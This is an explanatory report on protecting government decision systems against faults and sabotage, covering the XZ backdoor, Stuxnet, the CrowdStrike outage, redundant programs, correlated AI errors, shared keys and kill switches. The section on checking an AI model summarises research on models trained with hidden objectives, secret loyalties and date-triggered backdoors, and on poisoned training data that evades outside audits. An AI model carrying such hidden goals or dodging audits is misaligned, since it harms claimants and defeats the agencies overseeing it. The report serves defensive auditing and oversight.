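Systematic rebuilding could have caught the XZ backdoor even if it had caused no noticeable delay. *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025) proposes rebuilding suspect packages from independently obtained source archives and checking that the results match. AI may help with comparing versions. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 classified the sabotaged XZ release as malicious after comparing it with an earlier one, while a smaller model, working from its own summary of the changes, classified them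 as harmless. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the case was already famous and accounts of it may have been in the models' training data.

### Checking an AI model

An AI model has no source code that fully explains its behaviour. A fingerprint can show that the model in use is the file the agency tested, but not whether someone tampered with the training. Most agencies could not afford to repeat the training for comparison. When the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the agency cannot calculate the fingerprint, so the contract should require notice of every change.

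Auditors can instead test the model from outside, inspect its internals or screen its training data. Testing from outside is the easiest, because auditors only have to question the model and read its answers. In a 2025 exercise run by Marks and colleagues, some teams trained models with hidden objectives and others tried to discover them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking a model directly never revealed its objective under realistic conditions. In Lamerton and Roger's own audits, testing from outside found planted loyalties only when the auditors knew whom the models favoured, and usually missed them even then.

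Inspecting the model's internals worked better in the 2025 exercise. Auditors recovered hidden objectives using a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns people can interpret. Other researchers found that a simple statistical test of internal activity could detect models with backdoors like the one that responded to a date, but nobody yet knows whether the test would work on a model trained to defeat it. Both methods also require the model's file, which commercial suppliers rarely share.

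Lamerton and Roger had more success checking the training data. They used an AI monitor to rate random samples for anything worrying, and it picked out planted examples, though with more false alarms as the examples became rarer. Screening can still miss harmful data that looks innocent.

A commercial model's training data is also much larger. Suppose 250 planted documents, the number in the Anthropic experiment, are among 10 million. A random sample of 300 has less than a 1 per cent chance of including one of them, so a monitor has to read everything. If it catches 90 per cent of the planted documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, it will list 225 planted documents and about 10,000 harmless ones. Ten people who each read 50 a day could check them in about four weeks.

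Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record what data they used and where it came from, which makes screening easier. The record for each batch should include its source, date and fingerprint, and the name of whoever added it. If investigators later find that one source was corrupt, they can use the records to identify every model trained on it. An agency that further trains a model on its own case files can keep such records from the start. It should ask for an independent auditor, with access to both the model and the data, to check the supplier's part of the training. Banerjee and Aarne consider all these defences underdeveloped, so an agency should not treat a clean audit as proof that a model is safe.

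### Investigating an unexplained failure

Staff tend to blame a failure on a cause they have seen before. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, took advantage of this. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant by changing their speed while the control room's displays showed normal readings. Centrifuges like these often broke down anyway, so staff could easily blame faulty equipment. An instrument independent of the plant's control system might have shown them the true speed.

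Suppose monitoring picks up the district from the earlier example, where the system refused all 70 of the day's claims. A backdoor could cause this, but so could a damaged address file.

Investigators should first preserve the evidence, because restarting a server erases its memory and reinstalling the software may destroy the only altered copy. They should copy the memory, disks, logs, model and instructions, record a digital fingerprint of each copy, note everyone who handles it, and store it where the system's administrators cannot change it.

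Next, they should try to reproduce the failure by running the same 70 claims through a clean copy of the approved version on separate machines. If the clean copy decides the claims correctly, they can swap in parts from the failed system one at a time until the error returns. If the clean copy also refuses every claim, the fault is probably in the approved version or the data.

A failure that investigators cannot reproduce may have been a passing hardware error, as in Schaerbeek, but it could also have been sabotage. The slowdown caused by the XZ backdoor disappeared in some of Freund's test conditions, and he suspected that the backdoor's author had arranged this to hinder analysis.

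The investigators should then ask who benefits from the errors and whether the errors cluster. A beneficiary alone is weak evidence of sabotage, because almost every error benefits someone. Any wrongly refused claim, for example, saves the treasury money. The evidence is stronger if the beneficiary also had access to the system and the errors follow a pattern that would serve them.

Clustering is more informative, though accidents cluster too. Suppose the agency believes that 2 per cent of its unexplained failures are sabotage. It also estimates that errors would fall almost entirely on one district in 60 per cent of sabotage cases and 5 per cent of accidents. By Bayes' rule, the probability of sabotage after seeing such a cluster is

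(0.02 × 0.6) ÷ (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.012 ÷ 0.061 ≈ 20 per cent.

The cluster makes sabotage about ten times as likely as before, but an accident is still four times as likely as sabotage. The result depends heavily on the assumed share of unexplained failures caused by sabotage, for which no agency has good data. If that share were 10 per cent, the probability of sabotage would be 57 per cent.

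Searching for patterns can also mislead. If analysts group the errors by district, age, birthplace and a dozen other traits, they may find a striking cluster in 30 per cent of accidents. Using that figure instead of 5 per cent lowers the probability of sabotage to about 4 per cent. Analysts should therefore write down which groups they will examine before they look at the errors, or test any cluster they find on a new set of cases.

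The investigators should then compare the time the errors began with the records of changes, including the supplier's. Suppose they find that someone made an unrecorded change to the system the day before the errors began, which they would expect in 50 per cent of sabotage cases and 5 per cent of accidents. If this evidence is independent of the clustering, it raises the probability of sabotage from 20 to about 71 per cent. That justifies a serious inquiry, but the change could also be an emergency repair that a technician made at night and forgot to record.

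Until the evidence is much stronger than that, the investigators should keep both explanations open. They can note beside each finding how likely it would be in an accident and in sabotage, and have one person argue for each explanation. Wheeler warns that a tampered compiler's misbehavior will often look like a mysterious defect, and programmers who work around it leave the sabotage in place.

Freund first thought that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of XZ, but then found that the problem was in the original project. He thought it more likely that the maintainer was involved than that an intruder had taken over the maintainer's computer, because the maintainer had discussed "fixes" for the resulting errors on several mailing lists. He therefore reported the problem to Debian and other distributors, not to the project itself. An agency should likewise avoid relying on the people whose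 changes it is investigating.

### Acting before the cause is known

The agency should stop the wrong decisions as soon as it has copied the evidence, because claimants lose the same money whatever the cause. In the example, 63 of the 70 daily refusals are wrong. If the agency waits 20 days for the investigators to finish, it will wrongly refuse another 1,260 claims. If clerks decided the district's claims instead, at ten minutes each, the work would take about 12 hours a day. Investigators may want to leave the system running to watch a suspected intruder, but they can usually do this on a copy that doesn't decide real claims.

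Other decisions do depend on the cause.

| | If it was an error | If it was sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| **Restoring the system** | Use the latest copy from before the error began | Use a copy from before the saboteur got in, or rebuild from source, and replace all keys and passwords |
| **Legal action** | Perhaps a claim against the supplier or an inquiry into negligence | A criminal investigation, which must establish who did it and what they intended |
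| **Public statement** | Explain the cause and how to get a correction | Do the same, but hold back details that would help the saboteur |

Restoring the system is the most urgent of these, and a wrong guess about the cause can undo the repair. The attackers in Albania had access for about 14 months before they destroyed anything. An agency in that position with only 30 days of backups would restore the intruder's access along with its own files. If investigators are still unsure of the cause when the system has to come back online, the agency should restore it as if it had been sabotaged. This takes longer but does no harm if the cause was an accident.

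Prosecutors need far more certainty than engineers do. A 71 per cent probability is a good reason to replace every password, but it is far too low to convict anyone. A "bugdoor", a planted flaw that looks like an honest mistake, also lets its author claim it was an accident. Lins and colleagues suggest that courts could punish an attempt like the one on XZ even if nobody ever used the backdoor, provided investigators can identify those responsible and prove they meant harm. They accept that this approach would probably not reach intelligence services.

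The public needs to know straight away which decisions may be wrong and what to do about them. If officials don't yet know the cause, they should say so, because calling the failure a glitch or an attack too early makes it harder to revise that judgment later. Once they have evidence, they can say how strong it is, as the Belgian experts did after Schaerbeek.

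## Limiting how much one failure can damage

Finding and investigating a fault takes time, and the system usually keeps deciding cases meanwhile. An agency can limit in advance how many people a fault will affect by releasing changes gradually, delaying decisions that are hard to undo, checking one system against another, and requiring several people to approve dangerous actions. These measures can work even against faults that nobody predicted, but each has weaknesses.

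### Releasing changes in stages

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a day, and an update makes 2 per cent of them wrong. If the agency installs the update everywhere and takes 30 days to notice, the system makes 100,000 × 0.02 × 30 = 60,000 wrong decisions. If the agency first tries the update on a random 1 per cent of cases for a week, the new version makes 7,000 decisions, about 140 of them wrong. Reviewers who check 299 of the 7,000 at random have a 99.8 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrong decision, and would typically see about six.

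Six errors mean little unless the agency knows how many the old version makes. It can run the old version on the same 7,000 cases, without letting the results take effect, and examine every case where the two versions differ. This takes little work for a system with fixed rules. If the update was only supposed to make the system faster, one unexplained difference is reason enough to stop the release.

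A trial can miss faults that affect people or dates outside it. A group that makes up one case in 10,000 will average less than one member among the 7,000, so the agency should add extra cases from small groups. A trial that finishes before the end of the tax year won't test rules that apply only then, or reveal a backdoor set to activate on a later date. Someone also has to check whether the trial's results are accurate. Robodebt had a pilot, but officials judged the scheme by its savings.

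Staged release also slows repairs. If the running version has the 2 per cent fault and the update fixes it, a week's trial leaves 99,000 decisions a day with the old version, which makes another 13,860 mistakes over the week. For an urgent repair, the agency might shorten the trial to a day or delay the affected decisions until the trial ends.

A cap limits how many decisions of one kind the system can make in a day without someone's approval. If an agency normally raises 200 debts a day, a cap of 300 stops a faulty update from raising 20,000 overnight. For an AI agent, the cap belongs in the service that grants its permissions, because an agent that misreads its task may also misread a limit in its instructions.

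Caps do not prevent damage below the limit, such as the 63 valid claims a day refused by the backdoor described earlier. Managers will also want to raise the caps whenever work piles up, so the person who approves an increase should not be responsible for clearing the backlog.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released an update that made Windows machines crash, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024). The Hacker News (2024) reports that the update disabled millions of devices.

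The update was a file of rules for recognising attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definitions behind these rules listed 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. The mismatch had done no harm since February because earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st place, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed, which made Windows crash too.

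A separate program, the validator, had checked the file before release, but it also assumed there would be 21 values. Several earlier rule files had worked without trouble, which made the system look safer than it was.

TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* describes how the company already released new versions of its software in stages, starting with its own computers. Rule files were not released this way. In its analysis, the company says such a file is configuration data, not code, which is technically correct, but the file could still stop a computer. Governments risk making the same distinction when they change a fraud threshold, a benefit rate or an agent's instructions. How carefully an agency releases a change should depend on what the change can affect, whether or not programmers call it software.

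CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and added a check that stops the program reading past the end of its list. It also began testing every new rule file and releasing it in stages, first to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups, with a waiting period after each step. If problems appear, CrowdStrike withdraws the file. It also gave customers more control over when and where they receive updates. The company hired two outside firms to review its code and commissioned an independent review of its development process.

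Staged release is probably the most valuable of these changes, because trying an update on a small group of computers first would reveal almost any fault that crashes them soon after installation. A test for the 21st value prevents only one mistake. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99 per cent of the Windows machines were back online.

Security companies have a good reason to release updates quickly, since customers without the latest rules are exposed to the newest attacks. A benefits agency needs to wait longer between updating a test group of computers and updating the rest, because the test computers could keep running while paying the wrong amounts, and reviewers might need several days to notice. Letting customers choose when to install updates helps a ministry that wants its most urgent systems updated last, but customers can't all wait for others to go first.

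### Delaying what is hard to undo

An agency can rank its decisions by how hard they would be to reverse, and require notice and review before the least reversible ones take effect. The delays in this table are suggestions.

| Decision | What undoing it takes | Suitable delay |
|---|---|---|
| Granting an allowance | Stopping later payments; recovering earlier ones may cause hardship | None |
| Stopping a regular payment | Paying arrears, which may come too late to prevent an eviction | Notice first, with payments continuing meanwhile |
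| Taking a debt from someone's wages | A refund, though the person may have had to borrow | Several weeks, and a check by an official |
| Erasing a record | Restoring an older copy, if one exists | Hide it at once, erase it months later |
| Declaring an election winner | A court case or a new election | Until the audit ends |
| Releasing personal data | Nothing brings it back | A person approves each release beforehand |

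A delay before each order takes effect gives the person affected time to object and the agency time to discover its own mistake. Suppose a system issues 1,000 orders a day to take money from people's wages, 20 of them wrong, and each order waits 28 days. If staff discover the fault on the 28th day, they can cancel all 560 wrong orders before anyone loses money. But the delay has to be longer than the time it takes to find a fault. If random checks usually take six days to reveal one, a three-day delay will mostly postpone the harm.

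How many people object depends on the notice. In the first illustration of the complaint formula, only 5 per cent of errors led to a useful complaint, so complaints would catch one of the day's 20 wrong orders. A clear letter that showed the figures and explained which document would disprove them might lead to many more useful complaints. If 90 per cent of people noticed the error, 60 per cent of those contested it and officials believed 80 per cent of those, complaints would catch eight or nine of the 20. Robodebt's letters, by contrast, didn't explain the debt.

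Delays can be expensive. Suppose an agency decides to stop 1,000 monthly payments of 280, and 20 of these decisions are wrong. Continuing the payments for a month's notice period costs 980 × 280 = 274,400 in payments to people who were not entitled to them. It also ensures that the other 20 households receive the 5,600 they are owed. To break even, the agency would have to value each wrongly stopped payment at 49 times its amount, unless it recovered some of the overpayments.

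The agency might still give everyone a month's notice if a missed payment often leads to eviction. Or it could delay only the 100 decisions with the weakest evidence. If those included 15 of the 20 mistakes, the cost would fall to 85 × 280 = 23,800, and the delay would still protect three-quarters of the households affected by mistakes. The payroll check that HMRC adopted after the child benefit error could help identify which decisions to delay.

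Designers can also make actions easier to undo. An agent that clears a backlog can mark claims as "ready to close" but leave them open for two weeks, and it can draft letters to be sent later. If the registry saves the old value and the agent's version each time an agent changes a record, staff can reverse all of a faulty version's changes together. They will still have to trace any copies of those records that other agencies made.

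Some decisions, such as blocking payments to a stolen bank account, are too urgent for the delay and need an exception. A saboteur or an impatient minister may call other actions urgent to avoid the delay too, so a second person should approve each exception, and an outside auditor should see how often the agency makes them.

### Two programs that make the same mistake

A second system can stop a wrong decision before it takes effect, provided the two systems don't go wrong on the same cases. Suppose each is wrong in 0.5 per cent of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 0.005² = 0.0025 per cent of cases, or 250 people in a population of 10 million.

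Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write their own versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a simplified missile-defence program and told them not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

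Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed, and on two of those tests eight did. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, only about 127 tests would have had more than one failure.

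Programmers at both universities made some of the same mistakes. For example, the program had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the angle between the other two can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson judged that such errors came from the difficulty of the problem, not from a badly written specification.

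The experiment covered one small program by mostly inexperienced programmers. Supporters of the voting method criticised it strongly, and the pair responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally claimed only that calculations that assume independent failures can make the method look much more reliable than it is, not that using several versions never works.

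The reason is that some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, use θ for the share of all the versions people might write that would fail on a particular case. If an agency picks two versions at random, the chance that both fail on that case is θ². Averaged over all cases, the chance of joint failure is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

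where E means the average and Var(θ) measures how much θ varies between cases. The usual estimate for independent failures, (E[θ])², leaves out the second term. It is right only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose half of all versions fail on each of the hardest 1 per cent of cases, and none fail on the rest. An average version then fails on 0.5 per cent of cases, as in the earlier example, so assuming independence still gives a joint failure rate of 0.0025 per cent for two versions. But the true rate is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.25 per cent, a hundred times as high. In a population of 10 million, both versions would be wrong about 25,000 people instead of 250.

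Adding a third program and taking a majority vote doesn't help in this example. On the hard cases, the chance that at least two of the three fail is 3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³ = 0.5. The vote is therefore wrong in 0.5 per cent of all cases, as often as a single program. If 60 per cent of versions failed on each hard case, voting would make the results worse, because the majority would be wrong on about 65 per cent of them.

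An agency does better to use two programs and have clerks check the cases where they disagree. In the same example, the programs disagree about 50,000 people and are both wrong about at most 25,000, whereas a single program would be wrong about 50,000 with no warning. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. For a benefits agency, the equivalent is a short pause before it refuses or reduces a payment.

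Reviewers also need to check some cases on which both programs agree. If both are wrong in 0.25 per cent of all cases, about 1,200 careful reviews give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such case. Much lower rates are impractical to measure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

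Knight and Leveson's students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the most difficult. So an agency could at least ask both of its teams which provisions of the law gave them the most trouble, settle what those provisions mean, and write extra tests for them.

### Whether AI models fail together

AI has made it cheap to write a second version of a program, so a government might hope to use two coding tools instead of two expensive teams. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with programs written by AI. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry test.

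On 429 of a million tests, at least two of the 48 programs failed. About 115 such tests would be expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contained them. It appeared in all three languages and in programs from several tools. In 158 pairs of programs from different tools, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same tests.

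Voting still reduced failures on average, from 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 tests. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173. The worst groups of three still failed 419 tests, because a majority shared the same fault. Voting therefore protects well against one unusually bad program but weakly against a misunderstanding that several programs share.

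Models that make decisions directly also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An agency that buys the two best models may therefore find that their errors are less independent than it expected.

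The effect can follow a person from one organisation to another. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen interviewees at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. Some of the excluded applicants may have been poorly qualified, so error may not explain the whole gap. But someone whom one model wrongly rejects cannot count on a different model to correct the mistake at the next office.

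More recent evidence from law is closer to government work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The similarity between models' answers depended more on how capable the models were than on who made them. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

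That comparison puts voting at some disadvantage, because the panel included two models that scored below 60 per cent. A vote among the strongest few might have done better. A few questions also depended on documents the models did not have, so some shared errors came from the test. But at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, which suggests that disagreements are worth investigating even when the majority is wrong.

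A second model can therefore alert staff to possible errors by disagreeing with the first. Suppose model A misreads 1,000 tenancy agreements, and model B misreads 500 of them too. If B gives the same wrong answer as A in 60 per cent of those 500, 300 errors pass unnoticed and the other 700 cause a disagreement that a clerk can settle. The agency should not treat B's grading of A as a measure of A's accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate less accurate models, partly because they mark shared mistakes as correct.

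Before buying a pair of models, the agency can measure how often they fail together on its own kind of case. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable method, which involves asking each model every question five times and counting how often both give the same wrong answer. Asking each question five times keeps a single unlucky answer from deciding the result. For housing claims, the agency could use past cases that experts decided from documents.

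### Buying from several suppliers

Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers, mainly to guard against coups and secret loyalties. If the government and the military depended on one provider, a secret loyalty or a security weakness in its models would affect every system they used. Models from different providers could also monitor one another.

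How much a second supplier helps depends on how the agency uses the two. Suppose each supplier's model has a 1 per cent chance of containing a backdoor, and that these chances are unrelated. With one supplier, every claimant has a 1 per cent chance of being exposed, all at once. If two suppliers each handle half the claims, the chance that at least one model has a backdoor rises to about 2 per cent, but a backdoor then usually exposes only half the claimants. The average number of claimants exposed stays the same, while the chance that all of them are exposed falls to 0.01 per cent.

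If two models from different suppliers assess every claim and clerks settle the disagreements, a backdoor in one model cannot decide a case alone. If backdoors occurred independently, both models would have one only 0.01 per cent of the time. But suppliers that both collect training data from the web could pick up the same planted documents, so the true figure could be much higher.

Checking every claim twice also takes a lot of staff. If the models disagree on 3 per cent of 100,000 claims a day, clerks have 3,000 cases to settle. At ten minutes each, that takes 500 hours, or about 71 people working seven-hour days. If the agency double-checks only the 10,000 refusals and the rate of disagreement is the same, seven or eight people could do it. Starting with refusals is reasonable, though other checks would have to catch false approvals.

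A second supplier also gives the agency a fallback if the first goes bankrupt, withdraws its service or raises its prices. This works even if both suppliers' models make the same mistakes, but the agency has to keep its instructions and tools working with both models. Each additional supplier with access to personal data is another organisation that could leak it.

### Sharing keys without losing them

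Some actions, such as changing a payment formula or unlocking the votes in an election, are too dangerous for one person to control. An agency can split the key for such an action into shares, give them to several people, and choose how many shares are needed to use it. Requiring more shares makes it harder for a thief or a group of dishonest holders to gather enough to act alone, but it also makes it more likely that lost shares will leave no one able to act.

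Suppose each of three holders has a 1 per cent chance of losing their share and a 1 per cent chance of having it stolen or misusing it, all independently. If all three must take part, losing any one share blocks the action, and the chance of this is 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97 per cent. If any two are enough, the action is blocked only when at least two holders lose their shares, and the chance falls to 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 per cent.

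| Shares needed | Chance that nobody can act | Chance that the wrong people can act |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 1% | 1% |
| Three of three | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.001% |

With two of three, lockout and misuse are each about 34 times less likely than with a single holder. Compared with three of three, lockout is a hundred times less likely, but misuse is about 300 times more likely. An agency that worries about both can use three of five, but it must find and train two more holders.

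The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for people who study codes and secure communication, planned to use Helios for its 2025 election of directors and officers. Helios is an online voting system whose results can be verified mathematically (IACR, 2025). Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the results, and all three parts were required. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* quotes the association's explanation that this prevented any two trustees from colluding to determine the outcome or read individual votes.

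One trustee, the cryptographer Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his private key. Without it, Helios could not finish decrypting the result, so the association had to annul the election. According to heise online's *WTF*, the association had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. The failure was at least obvious, and nobody took office on a false result.

The association then decided to require two of three shares in future, and Yung resigned as trustee and was replaced, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). Under the new rule, two trustees could collude to read people's votes, which the old rule prevented. That may well be the better risk for a professional association. A national election might need three of five shares, because an annulled vote and a broken secret ballot would both do serious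 harm.

These percentages hold only if the holders fail independently. If all three keep their shares on the same model of security device, one defect can destroy every share, and a minister who can dismiss all three may be able to make them cooperate. The agency should choose holders who answer to different institutions and store their shares differently. It should also ask them to prove regularly that their shares still work, and it should replace any lost share before a second goes missing. An association that ran such a test just before voting opened would find a missing key in time to issue new ones.

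Shared approval also fails if the people who share it approve every change they receive. Each of them needs to see the proposed change in plain terms, such as "deduct 50 per cent of earnings above 1,000 instead of 30", and have enough time to compare it with the law.

### Copies that have to agree

A government may keep several copies of a registry on different computers so that the registry survives if one breaks. The number of copies it needs depends on how a copy might fail. If every copy receives the same question and a reliable program takes the majority answer, 2*f* + 1 copies can tolerate *f* faulty ones, because the *f* + 1 correct copies form a majority. Three copies can therefore tolerate one failure.

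The problem is harder when the copies have to agree among themselves and a faulty one can send conflicting messages to the others, which engineers call a Byzantine fault. A copy that a saboteur controls might send one copy a message that a claimant earns 1,400 and another a message that she earns 2,400. Byzantine fault tolerance means that the correct copies still reach the same answer.

Suppose there are *n* copies, up to *f* of which may be faulty, and messages can arrive late. A faulty copy may never answer, so the system has to be able to act after hearing from *n* − *f*. Two groups of that size share at least 2(*n* − *f*) − *n* = *n* − 2*f* members. To prevent the groups from approving contradictory records, at least one shared member must be correct, because a correct copy will not approve both. Up to *f* of the shared members may be faulty, so *n* − 2*f* must be at least *f* + 1, which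 gives

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

To tolerate one faulty copy, the system therefore needs four copies, three of which must approve each change. Any two groups of three share at least two copies, so at least one shared copy is working correctly. With only three copies and two approvals, the two groups might share only the faulty copy, which could approve 1,400 with one partner and 2,400 with the other. Tolerating two faulty copies requires seven in total. Fewer can be enough if messages always arrive within a known time and carry signatures that nobody can forge, but an agency should not assume prompt delivery during an attack.

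None of this helps if all the copies have the same flaw. If four identical programs deduct 50 per cent instead of 30, they will agree on the wrong payment. The formula allows for at most *f* faulty copies, and here all *n* are faulty. Eckhardt and Lee point out that redundancy brings no gain in reliability in the extreme case where all versions share every design fault. Redundancy also doesn't help if one administrator's account can change every copy.

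Identical copies protect against a fault that strikes one machine, such as the probable memory error in Schaerbeek. Two other machines counting the same cards would almost certainly have outvoted the faulty one. An agency can get some protection against shared flaws by running different software on each machine, but only to the extent that the programs fail on different cases.

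## Stopping the system, falling back and putting things right

Staged releases, delays and shared keys give officials more time, but someone may still have to decide whether to switch off a system that could be making wrong decisions. Officials are less likely to put this off if the agency has already settled who may order a stop, what evidence is enough, and which functions must continue by other means.

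### Who may order a stop, and on what evidence

Ordering a stop should be easier than ending one. A duty officer who gets an alarm should be able to halt a function for 24 hours without asking anyone, and should not be penalised if the alarm proves false. A senior official can then extend the stop. Restarting should need the agreement of someone who doesn't run the system and has seen all the evidence, because managers with a backlog or a savings target will want to restart early. Robodebt resumed in 2017 after officials misled the Ombudsman who was reviewing it. A court or an independent auditor also needs the power to order a stop, in case the people in charge are causing the harm.

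How much evidence the officer needs depends on what the stop would cost. Let *S* be the harm the stop will cause, *L* the harm it would prevent if the fault is real, and *p* the probability that the fault is real. Stopping is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *S*, or *p* > *S* ÷ *L*.

The agency can estimate the threshold for each function in advance, so that nobody has to work it out during an emergency. It can then turn the threshold into triggers, such as the system refusing half of one district's claims in a day, or a running program's fingerprint not matching the approved version's.

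Banks face the same problem. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, an interviewee named Chabria says a plan for stopping an AI model has to settle who has the authority to stop it, what triggers the stop, what the fallback is, and who tells the regulator and the customers. Chabria argues that a switch isn't a control if nobody has tested it in live operation.

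### Debt collection, benefit payments and ambulances

The threshold differs so much between functions that a single rule for a whole agency would be dangerous.

| Function | Harm if it stops | Harm if it continues with a fault | Sensible first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt collection | Money arrives late, and some debtors become harder to trace | People who owe nothing lose wages or savings | Stop it |
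| Benefit payment | Every household goes without | Some households get too little or nothing | Keep paying the last correct amount |
| Emergency dispatch | Every caller waits longer, and some may die | Some ambulances go to the wrong place | Keep it running with an extra human check |

In an illustrative case, a debt agency collects 10 million a week. Pausing for a week delays that money, which at 5 per cent annual interest costs the agency about 9,600. If the suspected fault is real, a fifth of the debts are false, and another week of collection takes 2 million from people who owe nothing. Suppose the agency would refund all of it and values the hardship at only a tenth of the amount, or 200,000. It should then pause collection if the chance of a fault is above 9,600 ÷ 200,000, or about 5 per cent.

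That result assumes that all the money can still be collected after the pause. If the pause made 1 per cent of the week's money impossible to collect, the stop would cost 109,600 and the threshold would rise to 55 per cent. An agency should therefore find out how much money it would lose in a short pause. For most debts, such as those it can deduct from future wages, the loss is probably small.

Stopping a benefits system completely is hard to justify even when the fault is certain. If a fault wrongly cancels the payments of 5,000 households out of 100,000, switching the system off leaves all 100,000 without money. The agency has to find another way to protect the 5,000.

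An ambulance service that handles 500 calls a day can dispatch by hand, but this adds two minutes to each call, or 1,000 minutes a day. The fault sends five ambulances a day, or 1 per cent, to the wrong address and delays each by 20 minutes, a total of 100 minutes. Total delay is a poor measure, though, because a 20-minute delay can kill someone who would have survived a two-minute one. Having the call handler read the address back to each caller before an ambulance leaves would catch most of the wrong addresses and add perhaps ten seconds to each call. If the fault spread to a fifth of calls, manual dispatch would cause less total delay as well as fewer long delays.

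### Paying the last known amount

A partial stop halts the harmful part of a function and keeps the rest going. For the imaginary housing allowance, the agency could pay every household what it received in the last month before the fault began, and freeze penalties, debt recovery and deadlines for appeals. It has to choose that month carefully, because any errors in that month's payments will be repeated.

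Some of the frozen amounts will be wrong because people's circumstances change. If 3 per cent of 100,000 households would normally have had a change in payment that month, 3,000 get the wrong amount. If half receive 60 too little and half 60 too much, the underpayments come to 90,000, compared with 1.4 million if the agency had let the fault cancel 5,000 payments of 280. New claimants have no earlier amount, so they need a provisional payment based on a payslip or lease. The agency should also decide in advance not to reclaim small overpayments, or the freeze will create new debts.

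Errors build up as a freeze continues. At the same rate of change, up to 18,000 households could be on the wrong amount after six months. The order for a partial stop should therefore include an end date and name the person responsible for the repair.

After the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch benefits agency halted its intensive checks in 2020 and began to bring them back in phases only from 2025, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026). The government could not say how much was lost to fraud and error in a system that paid out about €20.7 billion in 2024. It pointed out that fraud is hidden anyway, so the pause may not be the main reason, but five years without those checks can't have helped. Halting them was understandable after what they had done to families. A shorter halt, with random checks in which nobody lost money before an official had heard their case, might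 have protected people and preserved some knowledge of the error rate.

### Stopping an AI agent

Market Connections' *From Adoption to Accountability* (2026), a two-page paper sponsored by the software company ServiceNow, reports that 29 per cent of US federal agencies have a documented "kill switch" procedure for shutting down an AI agent, and 8 per cent have a defined framework for responding to incidents. The figures come from a March survey of more than 200 government technology executives, according to GovExec's *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* (2026).

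The 29 per cent is therefore a share of respondents. The share of agencies could be higher or lower, because several respondents may work for the same one. Only 15 per cent said their agencies had fully or partly deployed agents, and another 22 per cent said theirs were running a pilot, so many of those without a procedure may have had nothing to stop yet. ServiceNow also has an interest in the result, since it sells software for supervising agents.

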